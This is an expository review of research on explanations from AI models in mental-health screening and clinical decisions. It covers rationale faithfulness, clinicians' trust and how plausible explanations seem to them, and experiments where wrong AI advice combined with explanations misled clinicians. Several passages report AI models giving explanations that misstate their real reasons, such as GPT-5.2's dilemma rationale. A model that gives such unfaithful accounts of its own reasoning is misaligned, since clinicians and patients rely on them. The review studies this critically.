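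There is also some evidence that models do not need written reasoning to rate symptoms. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, had 11 language models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder from recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Telling Llama-3.1 70B to think step by step lowered the correlation between its estimates and the participants' own symptom ratings from 0.426 to 0.412. The effect on other models was also small, with some improving and others getting worse, so the written steps may accompany the estimates without being needed to produce them. This does not hold for every model. The correlation for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, rose from 0.388 to 0.422 when it was set to reason for longer.

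The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a briefly described patient had heart disease, and asked for an explanation. Other models then predicted how the first would answer about a similar person who differed in one or two respects, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

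$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 of the remaining 30 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This counts against the argument, repeated in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), that a model has no access to information about how it made a prediction when it explains it.

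Still, the explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement in predictions, and between 5% and 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that this avoided active measures. But it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes. The study also described patients only as short lists of characteristics and included no psychiatric tasks, so the gains might be smaller for decisions based on an hour of conversation.

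To find out what would have changed the result, it is safer for a clinician to edit the transcript and run the model again than to rely on asking the model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models' own counterfactuals were either trivial, because they changed far more than necessary, or unreliable.

### Other meanings of "faithfulness"

Mental-health papers often use "faithfulness" for checks that do not examine the model's computation. Under the heading "Faithfulness of LLM Rationales", Kaliosis and colleagues report a test of groundedness. Three trained graduate students read 50 of the transcripts and judged 359 claims from the rationales that Llama-3.1 70B had written about those transcripts. By majority vote, they found that participants had directly mentioned 88.9% of the claims, that another 6.4% could be inferred, and that 3.6% had no support. They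 reached no majority on the rest.

The students also judged whether the model had drawn the right inference from what the person said. The inference was correct for 88.6% of claims, which leaves about 41 incorrect inferences, or nearly one per transcript. At least one student objected to 18.9% of the inferences.

Agreement between the students was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.424 for groundedness and 0.575 for correctness. Pairs of students gave the same answer about groundedness 95% of the time, but when almost every claim has support, much of that agreement would happen by chance. Kaliosis and colleagues dropped another question, on whether each claim overstated or understated the severity of symptoms, because alpha was only 0.038. This is a serious gap because the model was estimating severity.

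For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), mental-health professionals marked the passages that indicated depression in 1,017 social media posts. The paper defines an explanation's faithfulness as the share of those passages that it includes, so quoting the entire post would get a perfect score. Without examples to follow, GPT-4.1 scored 0.618 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.464. GPT-4.1 also rated the coherence of every explanation, including its own. The averages were all above 4.9 out of 5, even though Claude's explanations left out more than half of what the professionals had marked.

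These studies compare a rationale with a transcript or with experts' marks. They do not test whether changing something the model used changes the verdict, so they cannot show that the stated reason produced it. Kaliosis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the models reached their estimates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on clinical questions, similarly calls an explanation faithful if the facts it cites support the answer, but makes clear that it does not measure faithfulness in the causal sense.

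In *PIFU*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose a framework that separately measures plausibility, informativeness, faithfulness and utility. Twelve clinicians are to rate 200 explanations of posts about depression and anxiety. The paper describes the rating procedure but gives no results, and it is unclear whether any have appeared since.

The framework's measure of faithfulness does involve the classifier. It compares how much each input contributes to the output with and without the explanation added to the post, and counts the explanation as faithful if the contributions hardly change. But they would also hardly change if the classifier ignored a false explanation. The plausibility formula combines clinicians' ratings using a symbol that the paper does not define. If it means addition, higher ratings can produce lower plausibility, since two explanations rated 5 on everything get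 0.2 and two rated 2 on everything get 0.5.

### Evidence that depends on the verdict

Suicide-risk datasets can include reasons that annotators gave after reaching a verdict. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) used 1,635 Reddit posts. Annotators had first given each post one of four risk levels and then marked the words that supported that level. They marked words in all 1,024 posts above the lowest level, but in only 23 of the 611 posts at the lowest level.

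Their system also predicts a risk level first, then passes it to seven models that look for supporting words in the post. If the final level is the lowest, the system deletes any evidence those models found. It came third of 53 in a competition that rewarded agreement with the annotators.

It would work less well for someone trying to catch the system's mistakes. If the predicted level is too high, the seven models search for words that support the error. If the system gives a suicidal person the lowest level, the reviewer sees no evidence that might prompt a second look. The marked words also have little influence on the predicted level. Three rules can raise the level based on those words, but they applied to only eight posts.

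Shelat and colleagues also tried passing predictions through a layer of named clinical concepts, which a reader could easily take for the model's reasons. When they set every concept to zero, the score for predicting risk went from 0.736 to 0.740, because the model had another route from the text to the prediction. Removing the concepts in this way is a better test of faithfulness than any comparison with experts' marks.

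### Testing the prose by restoring the inputs

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) applied this kind of test to written explanations. The study used 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a classifier that predicts whether they will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid every combination of four expensive sources of data (an MRI scan, a PET scan, spinal fluid and a genetic test) and had language models turn the Shapley values into reports for a memory clinic. He then restored the hidden data and reran the classifier to check whether sentences such as "a PET scan would not change this assessment" were true. The study counted a change of at least 0.10 in the predicted probability as real.

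One fault arose before any language model was involved. Software has to fill in missing data, and the substitute values received between 12% and 23% of the total attribution. Filling gaps with the average hid the problem when the reference was also the average, because the two values were then identical. When the reference was a sample of real people, these substitutes received 18%. An explanation could likewise give credit to a questionnaire item that the patient skipped.

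The language models wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. The table gives the share of correct claims about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, and the share of correct claims about what a missing test would do. Another language model judged the first kind of claim from the Shapley values.

| Instructions | Open-weight models: direction | Open-weight models: missing test | Claude Sonnet 5.5: direction | Claude Sonnet 5.5: missing test |
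|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of missing data | 87% | 39% | 99.9% | 17% |
| List of missing data | 88% | 27% | 99.9% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 86% | 41% | 100% | 82% |
| Template, with claims checked and revised | 88% | 69% | 100% | 99.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never misreported a Shapley value, but without a template it was usually wrong about missing tests. A report can therefore give the attributions correctly and still mislead a doctor about the classifier. In some reports, the model wrote that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from the value substituted for the missing scan.

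Checking claims against the classifier corrected most of these errors, but a clinic cannot correct them this way because it has no result to restore for a test that the patient never had. It could still remove an input that it does have, rerun the classifier and compare the result with the written explanation. The automatic check also missed most errors of direction. Of 50 reports from the open-weight models, 27 contained a claim that contradicted the attributions or misstated a fact about the patient, according to annotations confirmed by a physician.

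### Checking a rationale against the transcript

A defender of rationales could reply that faithfulness matters less for them than for SHAP values, because a clinician can check a quotation against what the patient said but cannot check a SHAP value of 0.30 that way. If the patient did say that she wakes at 3 a.m. and has stopped seeing friends, this is evidence of depression whatever the model computed.

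That is a good reason to prefer rationales that quote the patient. Like a colleague's notes, they direct the clinician to particular passages, and she can catch an invented statement by looking for it. The PTSD study suggests that unsupported claims are fairly rare, at least in rationales from that model.

Checking the claims in a rationale does not reveal what it leaves out. A rationale for flagging the night-shift nurse, who has a newborn and no depression, could quote her accurately about broken sleep, exhaustion and not seeing friends, and every claim would pass even if it never mentioned the baby. Most people whom a screen flags have said something that supports the flag, so groundedness is likely to be high for false alarms as well as correct flags. This could be tested by having the model argue from the same transcript that the patient is not depressed. If that rationale is just as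 well grounded, groundedness is no reason to believe the flag.

The clinician has to read the whole transcript to find omissions, and once she has, she is relying on her own assessment. Reading everything is practical for the PTSD interviews, which lasted seven and a half minutes on average, but not for years of medical records, where a summary would save the most time.

She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she confirms the quotations about sleep and friends, then treats the model's high score as further support. The score adds little if it came from those statements, and the quotations do not confirm it if it came from something else, such as the interviewer's question about therapy. If the rationale is unfaithful, she cannot tell which is the case, so she cannot know how much weight to give the score beyond the patient's own words.

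## What clinicians, psychologists and patients find credible

A busy clinician will rarely reread a transcript to check an explanation. She is more likely to decide whether the explanation makes sense and move on. Many studies measure this kind of plausibility by asking people how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation seems. These ratings matter because staff can ignore a tool they distrust, but people can also give high ratings to an explanation that misdescribes the model or supports a wrong prediction.

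In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important before seeing any, and seeing several types did not significantly change their ratings. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of acute-care staff, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. Explanations could lead more staff to see these systems as reliable without making the systems any more reliable.

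### How experts rated CHiRPE

Fong and colleagues asked 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and research assistants to rate seven ways of presenting SHAP values from CHiRPE, their classifier for psychosis risk. The experts scored each format from 1 ("not interpretable") to 5 ("very interpretable") in a ten-minute questionnaire.

| Format | What the reader sees | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word plot | Bars for the most influential words | 2.18 |
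| Heat map | Text with each word coloured by its influence | 2.50 |
| Symptom plot | One bar for each group of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Selected sentence | The sentence with the highest average SHAP value | 4.25 |
| Narrative | A short paragraph with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Symptom plot and narrative | Both together | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | Paragraphs on several groups of symptoms | 4.21 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences to isolated words. This is understandable, since a bar beside a single word does not show what the patient said about it. But the four highest-rated formats did not differ significantly. The selected sentence was rated about as highly as the narratives, and it stays closest to the SHAP values and needs no extra language model.

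Fong and colleagues also asked raters whether each format matched how they would understand symptom information and whether it was clinically intuitive. On a seven-point scale, the word plot scored 2.0 for match and 1.8 for intuitiveness, while the symptom plot with a narrative scored 6.0 and 6.2. Only five people answered these questions.

The program started each narrative from the sentence with the highest average SHAP value towards psychosis risk. It gave this sentence and its neighbours to a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and told it to describe the symptom in a clinician-friendly paragraph of at most three sentences. It then prompted the model for a quotation from the transcript that clearly illustrated the symptom. The classifier's input was a summary, not the transcript, so the patient's quoted words may not be what affected the score.

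The paper's own example shows how the emphasis can shift. The selected sentence, which SHAP ranked highest, describes an interviewee who constantly dwells on past problems, which affect daily life. The narrative, headed "Ideas of Guilt", adds intrusive thoughts about moral concerns and intense, unexplained guilt at least once a week. Those details presumably came from the neighbouring sentences, which had lower average SHAP values. A reader would conclude that guilt was the main reason for the flag, although the selected sentence does not mention it.

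Fong and colleagues automatically checked the narratives for contradictions with their source text and found them in 6.76% of statements. They also measured how similar the two texts were in meaning. Neither check compared the narratives with the SHAP values, so there is no evidence that the narratives preserved the attributions.

The task may also be partly circular, because the labels seem to come from ratings of the same interviews. Trained research assistants assigned the labels, and the interview is itself an instrument for identifying people at high risk of psychosis. According to the questionnaire given to the experts, CHiRPE might remove the need for staff to rate the interview. If the research assistants did rate these interviews, they would have worked through the same 15 groups of symptoms, which would help to explain why the explanations seemed familiar.

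The experts' questionnaire also described CHiRPE as more than 90% accurate and did not mention any wrong predictions. About 84% of the transcripts came from people labelled as at risk, so a program that flagged everyone would have been 84% accurate. One version of CHiRPE flagged 93% of at-risk transcripts and 19% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 10% of people were at risk, only about 35% of its flags would be right, so most of the narratives staff read would be about people who were not at risk. The study doesn't show how experts would rate those narratives.

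One expert said it was unclear whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary, so people can evidently find an explanation interpretable without knowing what the model read.

### What won trust in a Danish clinic

Interviews, unlike ratings, can show why people trust a tool. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The clinic's experimental model, PrISM, uses questionnaire answers and background facts to predict whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. Each psychologist assessed invented patients from a set of four, then looked at the model's predictions and explanations.

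The psychologists relied most on plots of the model's uncertainty. The software ran the model 100 times, randomly switching off about 5% of it each time, and showed the spread of the resulting probabilities for each treatment as a shape. A compact shape far from the others meant a clear case, and one psychologist said that overlapping shapes would call for a team review. The psychologists often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly. They also liked seeing reasons against a prediction beside the reasons for it, and they recognised many of the inputs as the questionnaire totals they used every day.

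In one case, an explanation was useful because it drew the psychologists' attention to a fact they had not expected but could check. The patient feared bridges and heights, but his questionnaire totals were all low, and the psychologists found him hard to assess. The model predicted a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered yes when asked whether he had one. Several of the psychologists had overlooked that answer but could confirm it in his record once they saw the explanation.

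The psychologists would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but not diagnose anyone, and one specifically objected to automatic rejections. All five wanted the model to include what patients wrote in their own words, which the psychologists use to spot suicide risk and unsuitable applications. They also hesitated when the explanation listed a demographic fact with no obvious causal link to the prediction.

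Agreement with the model strengthened trust in it. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then added that both might be wrong. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of the agreement also came from the model's training. One participant remarked that it thought like a screener, and it had in fact been trained on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists.

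The model's balanced accuracy, which gives each treatment equal weight, was 79% on patients reserved for testing. Kelly and colleagues did not show the psychologists any accuracy figures, and they do not report deliberately including a wrong prediction among the four cases. Four of the five participants already used generative AI privately and were cautiously optimistic about it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical team might have read the same charts differently.

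### Explanations do not always raise trust

Studies in other branches of medicine give mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. One of the three that found no effect included only two physicians and was mainly about developing a way to measure trust. Their search ended in March 2023, and none of the studies was about mental health.

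The largest of them surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan. Those who found an AI system's results more explainable were also more willing to trust and use it, but this may only mean that people who like a tool rate everything about it highly. A smaller study of cancer prescribing, also in the review, observed that some clinicians skipped the explanations and others used them to confirm what they already thought.

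A newer review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, is more favourable. Of 33 assessments of trust, 24 found an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. Trust fell in that study because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image, so the decrease seems reasonable. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) argues that researchers who treat higher trust as the goal neglect whether explanations help people recognise wrong predictions.

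In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised clinicians' trust by about 17.5% but did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate. Clinicians also trusted the AI more when they agreed with its diagnosis, giving an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 4.8 when they disagreed.

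There were only two possible diagnoses, so whenever the classifier and a clinician disagreed, one of them was wrong. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 81% on its test images, and the clinicians' was 66% without help, so the classifier was probably right in many of the cases where they trusted it least. Clinicians' trust depended much less on whether the classifier's reasons matched their own than on whether its diagnosis did. Among cases where they agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in reasons was only 0.09.

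Chanda and colleagues also told the clinicians when the classifier was uncertain. This made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. The Danish psychologists said they would look more closely at uncertain cases, and perhaps their more detailed plots would have that effect, but people do not always do what they say they would in an interview.

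Clinicians' ratings of a text can also depend on who they believe wrote it, even when no explanation accompanies it. In a Canadian experiment, 83 psychiatrists and residents read the same summaries of clinical notes and the same treatment recommendations for a fictional patient with depression. Some believed that AI had written them, and others that the patient's psychiatrist had. On a five-point scale, the summaries averaged 3.07 when attributed to AI and 3.48 when attributed to the psychiatrist. The recommendations averaged 2.44 and 2.73, respectively.

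Labelling a recommendation as AI-written clearly lowered its ratings only when the advice was correct. Participants rated bad advice poorly under either label, although the difference in the label's effect between good and bad advice was not statistically significant. The human label also implied that the author knew the patient, so the lower ratings may not reflect distrust of AI alone.

Participants were much better at spotting bad advice than bad summaries. They rated incorrect recommendations 1.80 on average, against 3.37 for correct ones. Poor summaries contained irrelevant details and could omit important information such as a drug's side effects, yet participants still rated them 2.95 on average, against 3.60 for good ones. People may be similarly lenient with explanations that leave out something important.

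### What lay users make of a depression-risk app

Patients may see explanations too, and they usually have less knowledge to judge them with. In *Unlocking Empowerment*, Bottesch, Terhorst and Förster tested explanations in an app that predicts depression risk from phone data and users' reports on topics such as sleep and social contact. They randomly assigned 409 German-speaking adults to see only a prediction (135 people), a prediction with LIME's list of the most important inputs (136), or a prediction with a counterfactual explanation (138).

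Counterfactuals significantly raised people's intention to use the app compared with the prediction alone. They also raised both parts of a measure of empowerment, which were understanding one's mental health and feeling able to improve it. LIME's lists had no significant effect on any of these. Neither type of explanation significantly changed people's intention to act on the app's output, but the prediction itself did. That intention averaged 4.70 out of 7 among people who saw a high-risk prediction and 4.31 among those who saw a low-risk one.

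The rise in empowerment may not be a good result. Participants felt more able to improve their mental health, but a counterfactual shows only what would lower the model's prediction. The software also favoured changes that were feasible for the user, so the explanations would have read like advice. Some of that advice may well have been good, but the app gave it without evidence about its effects.

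The participants also could not know whether a prediction was right. The model correctly identified 68% of depressed people and 87% of the others. In the original data, 19% of people were depressed. At that rate, only about 55% of high-risk predictions would be correct, so someone could feel empowered by an explanation of a false alarm.

Bottesch and colleagues point out that no participant saw a prediction about themselves. Each took the place of a hypothetical user, whose data came from a real person in the dataset. Someone who has just learned that an app has classified her as depressed may react quite differently.

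Doctors may also use these results to persuade patients. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. One family physician described showing patients information on a computer to help convince them that they need more tests or a different medicine. Patients may then take the output as independent support for the doctor's view, even if both are based on the same symptoms.

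### What a fit with clinical expectations proves

Some researchers consider plausibility the right goal for explanations. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users wanted explanations linked to the context of care and never asked how the algorithm worked. But the paper acknowledges that users can find an explanation meaningful even if it misdescribes the model, gets facts wrong or conflicts with what specialists know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, suggests that a simpler explanation may increase trust more than one that is more likely to be true.

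A better argument for checking explanations against clinicians' expectations is that those expectations reflect knowledge of mental illness. A depression model that relies on low mood and poor sleep seems more likely to work in another clinic than one that relies on patients' ID numbers. An explanation that surprises a clinician is therefore a good reason to investigate the model.

An explanation that matches expectations provides less information, because a faulty model can produce one too. Suppose that a share *s* of the models a developer might build are sound. Let *a* be the chance that a sound model gives a plausible explanation, and *b* the chance that a faulty one does. Then

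$$\text{chance that a model with a plausible explanation is sound} = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + b\,(1-s)}$$

How much a plausible explanation should raise confidence in a model depends on how often faulty models also give one. Suppose half of the models are sound and 95% of those give plausible explanations. If 30% of faulty models do too, a plausible explanation raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to 76%. If 90% of faulty models do, the chance rises only to 51%.

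These numbers are invented, but screening for mental illness is probably closer to the 90% case, because the shortcuts models take there tend to involve factors like past therapy, which any clinician would expect to matter. Rewriting an explanation in clinical prose could raise *b* further, since a language model told to describe a symptom for clinicians will usually produce something that sounds clinical, whatever sentence it receives. The formats that experts rate highest may therefore be the least useful for finding faults.

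Plausibility ratings also unfairly penalise faithful explanations of models that work in implausible ways, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out. A developer who chooses between explanation methods by their ratings may then pick the one that hides the model's implausible workings. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people judge the steps of an explanation by how well they match what they already know, whether or not the model is correct.

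Few studies collect clinicians' views on predictions that seem wrong. *DepressLLM* (2025), which presents a model that detects depression from people's written accounts of their lives, is a partial exception. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which the model made a very confident prediction that contradicted the person's PHQ-9 result. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four.

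This could mean that the PHQ-9 misclassified many of these people, which is quite possible for a short questionnaire. The model's explanations could also have swayed the psychiatrists, who presumably read them, since they commented on the model's reasoning. Asking other psychiatrists to judge the same accounts without seeing the prediction or the explanation would help separate the two possibilities.

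Clinicians may also differ about what is plausible. In *DepressionAgent* (2026), clinicians rated the reasoning of a system that combines evidence from text, speech and video, and 82% of their ratings for coherence were at or above the middle of the scale. A majority of raters approved of one step in the reasoning in nine cases out of ten, and of another in 11 out of 12, but agreement between raters (kappa) was only 0.16 and 0.18. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings are favourable, so these values do not prove serious disagreement. They do mean that approval by a majority is weak evidence that another clinician would approve of the same cases.

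A control condition would make ratings like CHiRPE's more informative. Qwen3-4B could write one narrative from the sentence with the highest SHAP value and another from a random sentence in the same interview, and experts could rate both without knowing which was which. If the random narratives also scored about 4 out of 5, the experts would be rating the writing. If they scored much lower, the ratings would depend at least partly on what the classifier used.

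## How explanations change clinical decisions

Experts can rate an explanation highly and still make the decisions they would have made without it. To find out what an explanation does, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, including cases where the model is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance in the usual way, as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. People can also err by rejecting correct advice. An explanation improves decisions if it reduces one of these errors by more than it increases the other.

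In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed most accurately when AI advice came with marks on the image, and those without expertise in the task gained considerably. But the advice was always correct, so anything that made physicians more likely to follow it would have raised their accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the marks helped physicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

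### Choosing an antidepressant

The most informative experiment in psychiatry concerns treatment rather than screening. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts on psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Each clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

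Each clinician made five choices alone and 12 with a recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues simulated the recommendations, eight right and four wrong. They told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that nobody would form a general view of one model's accuracy. A wrong recommendation put a poor choice at the top of a list of five drugs, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

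Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, a general statement that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes, with no information specific to the patient. Feature-based explanations highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, as a short SHAP or LIME chart would. Heuristic explanations gave prescribing rules from two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

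| Explanation | Accuracy, right recommendation | Accuracy, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians choosing alone scored 0.357. Correct recommendations did not significantly raise this score, while incorrect ones, taken together, significantly lowered it. When Jacobs and colleagues analyzed each type of explanation separately, only the scores for incorrect recommendations with feature-based explanations differed significantly from those of clinicians choosing alone.

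Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between wrong advice given with a feature-based explanation (0.262, 95% CI 0.214 to 0.310) and wrong advice given without one (0.298, 95% CI 0.250 to 0.345). The explanations may have made the wrong advice more harmful or made no difference. Either way, the experiment is evidence against the hope that listing the important features will help clinicians notice bad advice.

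Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost the same as they scored without them. Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with only 5% for those who were "extremely familiar", even though the more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more useful.

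These low scores are a reason for caution. The unaided average is below the 0.5 given for a fair choice, so the clinicians often disagreed with the five experts or did not try very hard. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them online, largely through social media, and gave each a $20 gift card. No real patient took any of the drugs, so "wrong" here means contrary to the experts' consensus.

The harm would not have been visible in the clinicians' own ratings. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 when they chose alone and 3.62 after a wrong recommendation. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice.

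### Which features prompt clinicians to act

Clinicians may respond differently to a risk flag depending on which inputs the explanation lists. Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, asked clinicians to imagine a record system that flags patients at risk of suicide and gives a few details about why. Of the 68 who completed the survey, most were social workers, psychologists or counsellors, and none was a psychiatrist. When asked which details would change what they did, 94% chose increased thoughts of suicide, but 32% chose metabolic conditions such as diabetes, 31% heart conditions and 25% middle age.

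That could be a problem for models with hundreds of inputs. REACH VET, which the US Veterans Administration uses to identify veterans at risk of suicide, has 381. Suppose it gives two patients the same score, equally accurate for both. If one patient's explanation lists suicidal thoughts and the other's lists diabetes and age, many clinicians might act only for the first. The explanation would then cancel much of the benefit of a prediction that found risk where clinicians would not have looked.

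The survey is weak evidence that this would happen, however. Clinicians reported whether learning each fact would change their course of action, but a clinician who learns that a patient is thinking more about suicide should respond whether or not an algorithm is involved. The answers may therefore reflect how important the facts are rather than the effect of listing them as reasons. The clinicians were also responding to an imagined situation. A better test would give clinicians the same patient and score, and vary only which of the patient's characteristics the explanation highlights.

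### Advice that contradicts a first impression

Primary care physicians treat much of the depression that screening finds. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 420 of these physicians in the United States. Each read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of depression or ADHD and judged whether she was a good candidate for an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, or for a formal ADHD assessment. The physician then read about an AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision.

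Ryan and colleagues varied the length of the tool's description, which had no effect on decisions. They did not vary whether the tool explained its recommendation for the patient, so the experiment measures the influence of a recommendation, not of a post-hoc explanation.

| Physician's first judgement | Changed after AI recommended treatment or referral | Changed after AI recommended neither |
|---|---|---|
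| Good candidate | 4.6% | 21.6% |
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |

Two thirds of the physicians who had thought the patient unsuitable changed their minds when the AI recommended treatment or referral. Only 27% of that group said they would have decided differently without the AI. The physicians may not have noticed its influence or, as Ryan and colleagues suggest, may have been reluctant to admit it because they worried about liability.

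Some of the changes had nothing to do with the AI, since 18% of physicians who thought the patient unsuitable changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them. The first question used a five-point scale and the last required a yes or no, so physicians who were unsure could seem to switch. Advice to act had more influence than advice not to, but it was also expressed with more certainty, and either the content of the advice or its certainty could explain the difference. The vignettes had no correct answer, so a physician who followed the AI was not necessarily relying on it too much.

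### Psychologists and hiring decisions

Few experiments in psychological assessment use cases with a known correct answer. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism using a decision-support system. They were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. This gap is consistent with overreliance, but the cases the system got wrong may also have been harder for clinicians. Clinicians tended to be more confident when the system was on, and their confidence did not track the system's accuracy.

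Researchers have also varied explanations directly in personnel selection, another kind of psychological assessment. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* tested novices and people with more experience of the task. The accuracy of the AI advice mattered in every experiment, and explanations did not offset the harm when it was wrong. This agrees with the antidepressant experiment, although a poor hiring decision is a different kind of mistake from a missed case of depression.

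### Wrong advice in other branches of medicine

Other fields have larger experiments with clearer results. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is using a shortcut. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used records and chest X-rays to judge whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

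| | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Heat maps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. This is discouraging because the heat maps did show the fault. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some of the clinicians in Jabbour's study evidently missed this, or noticed it and still let the prediction influence them, although McCradden and colleagues expected anyone to notice a heat map on the wrong part of the body.

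Written explanations had a larger effect on lay people in a skin-disease experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The 623 participants each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a rationale from a language model. The table shows how much AI assistance changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

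| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The rationale made lay people follow the AI's advice more, whether or not the advice was right. Wrong advice was significantly more harmful with a rationale than with the prediction alone. Because the AI was usually right, people with rationales still had the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. However, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

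Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If *q* is the share of cases in which it is right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = q \times \text{gain when right} - (1-q) \times \text{loss when wrong}$$

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when *q* is about 58%. Lay people who behaved like Xu's participants would do better with the rationale if *q* were higher than that, and worse if it were lower.

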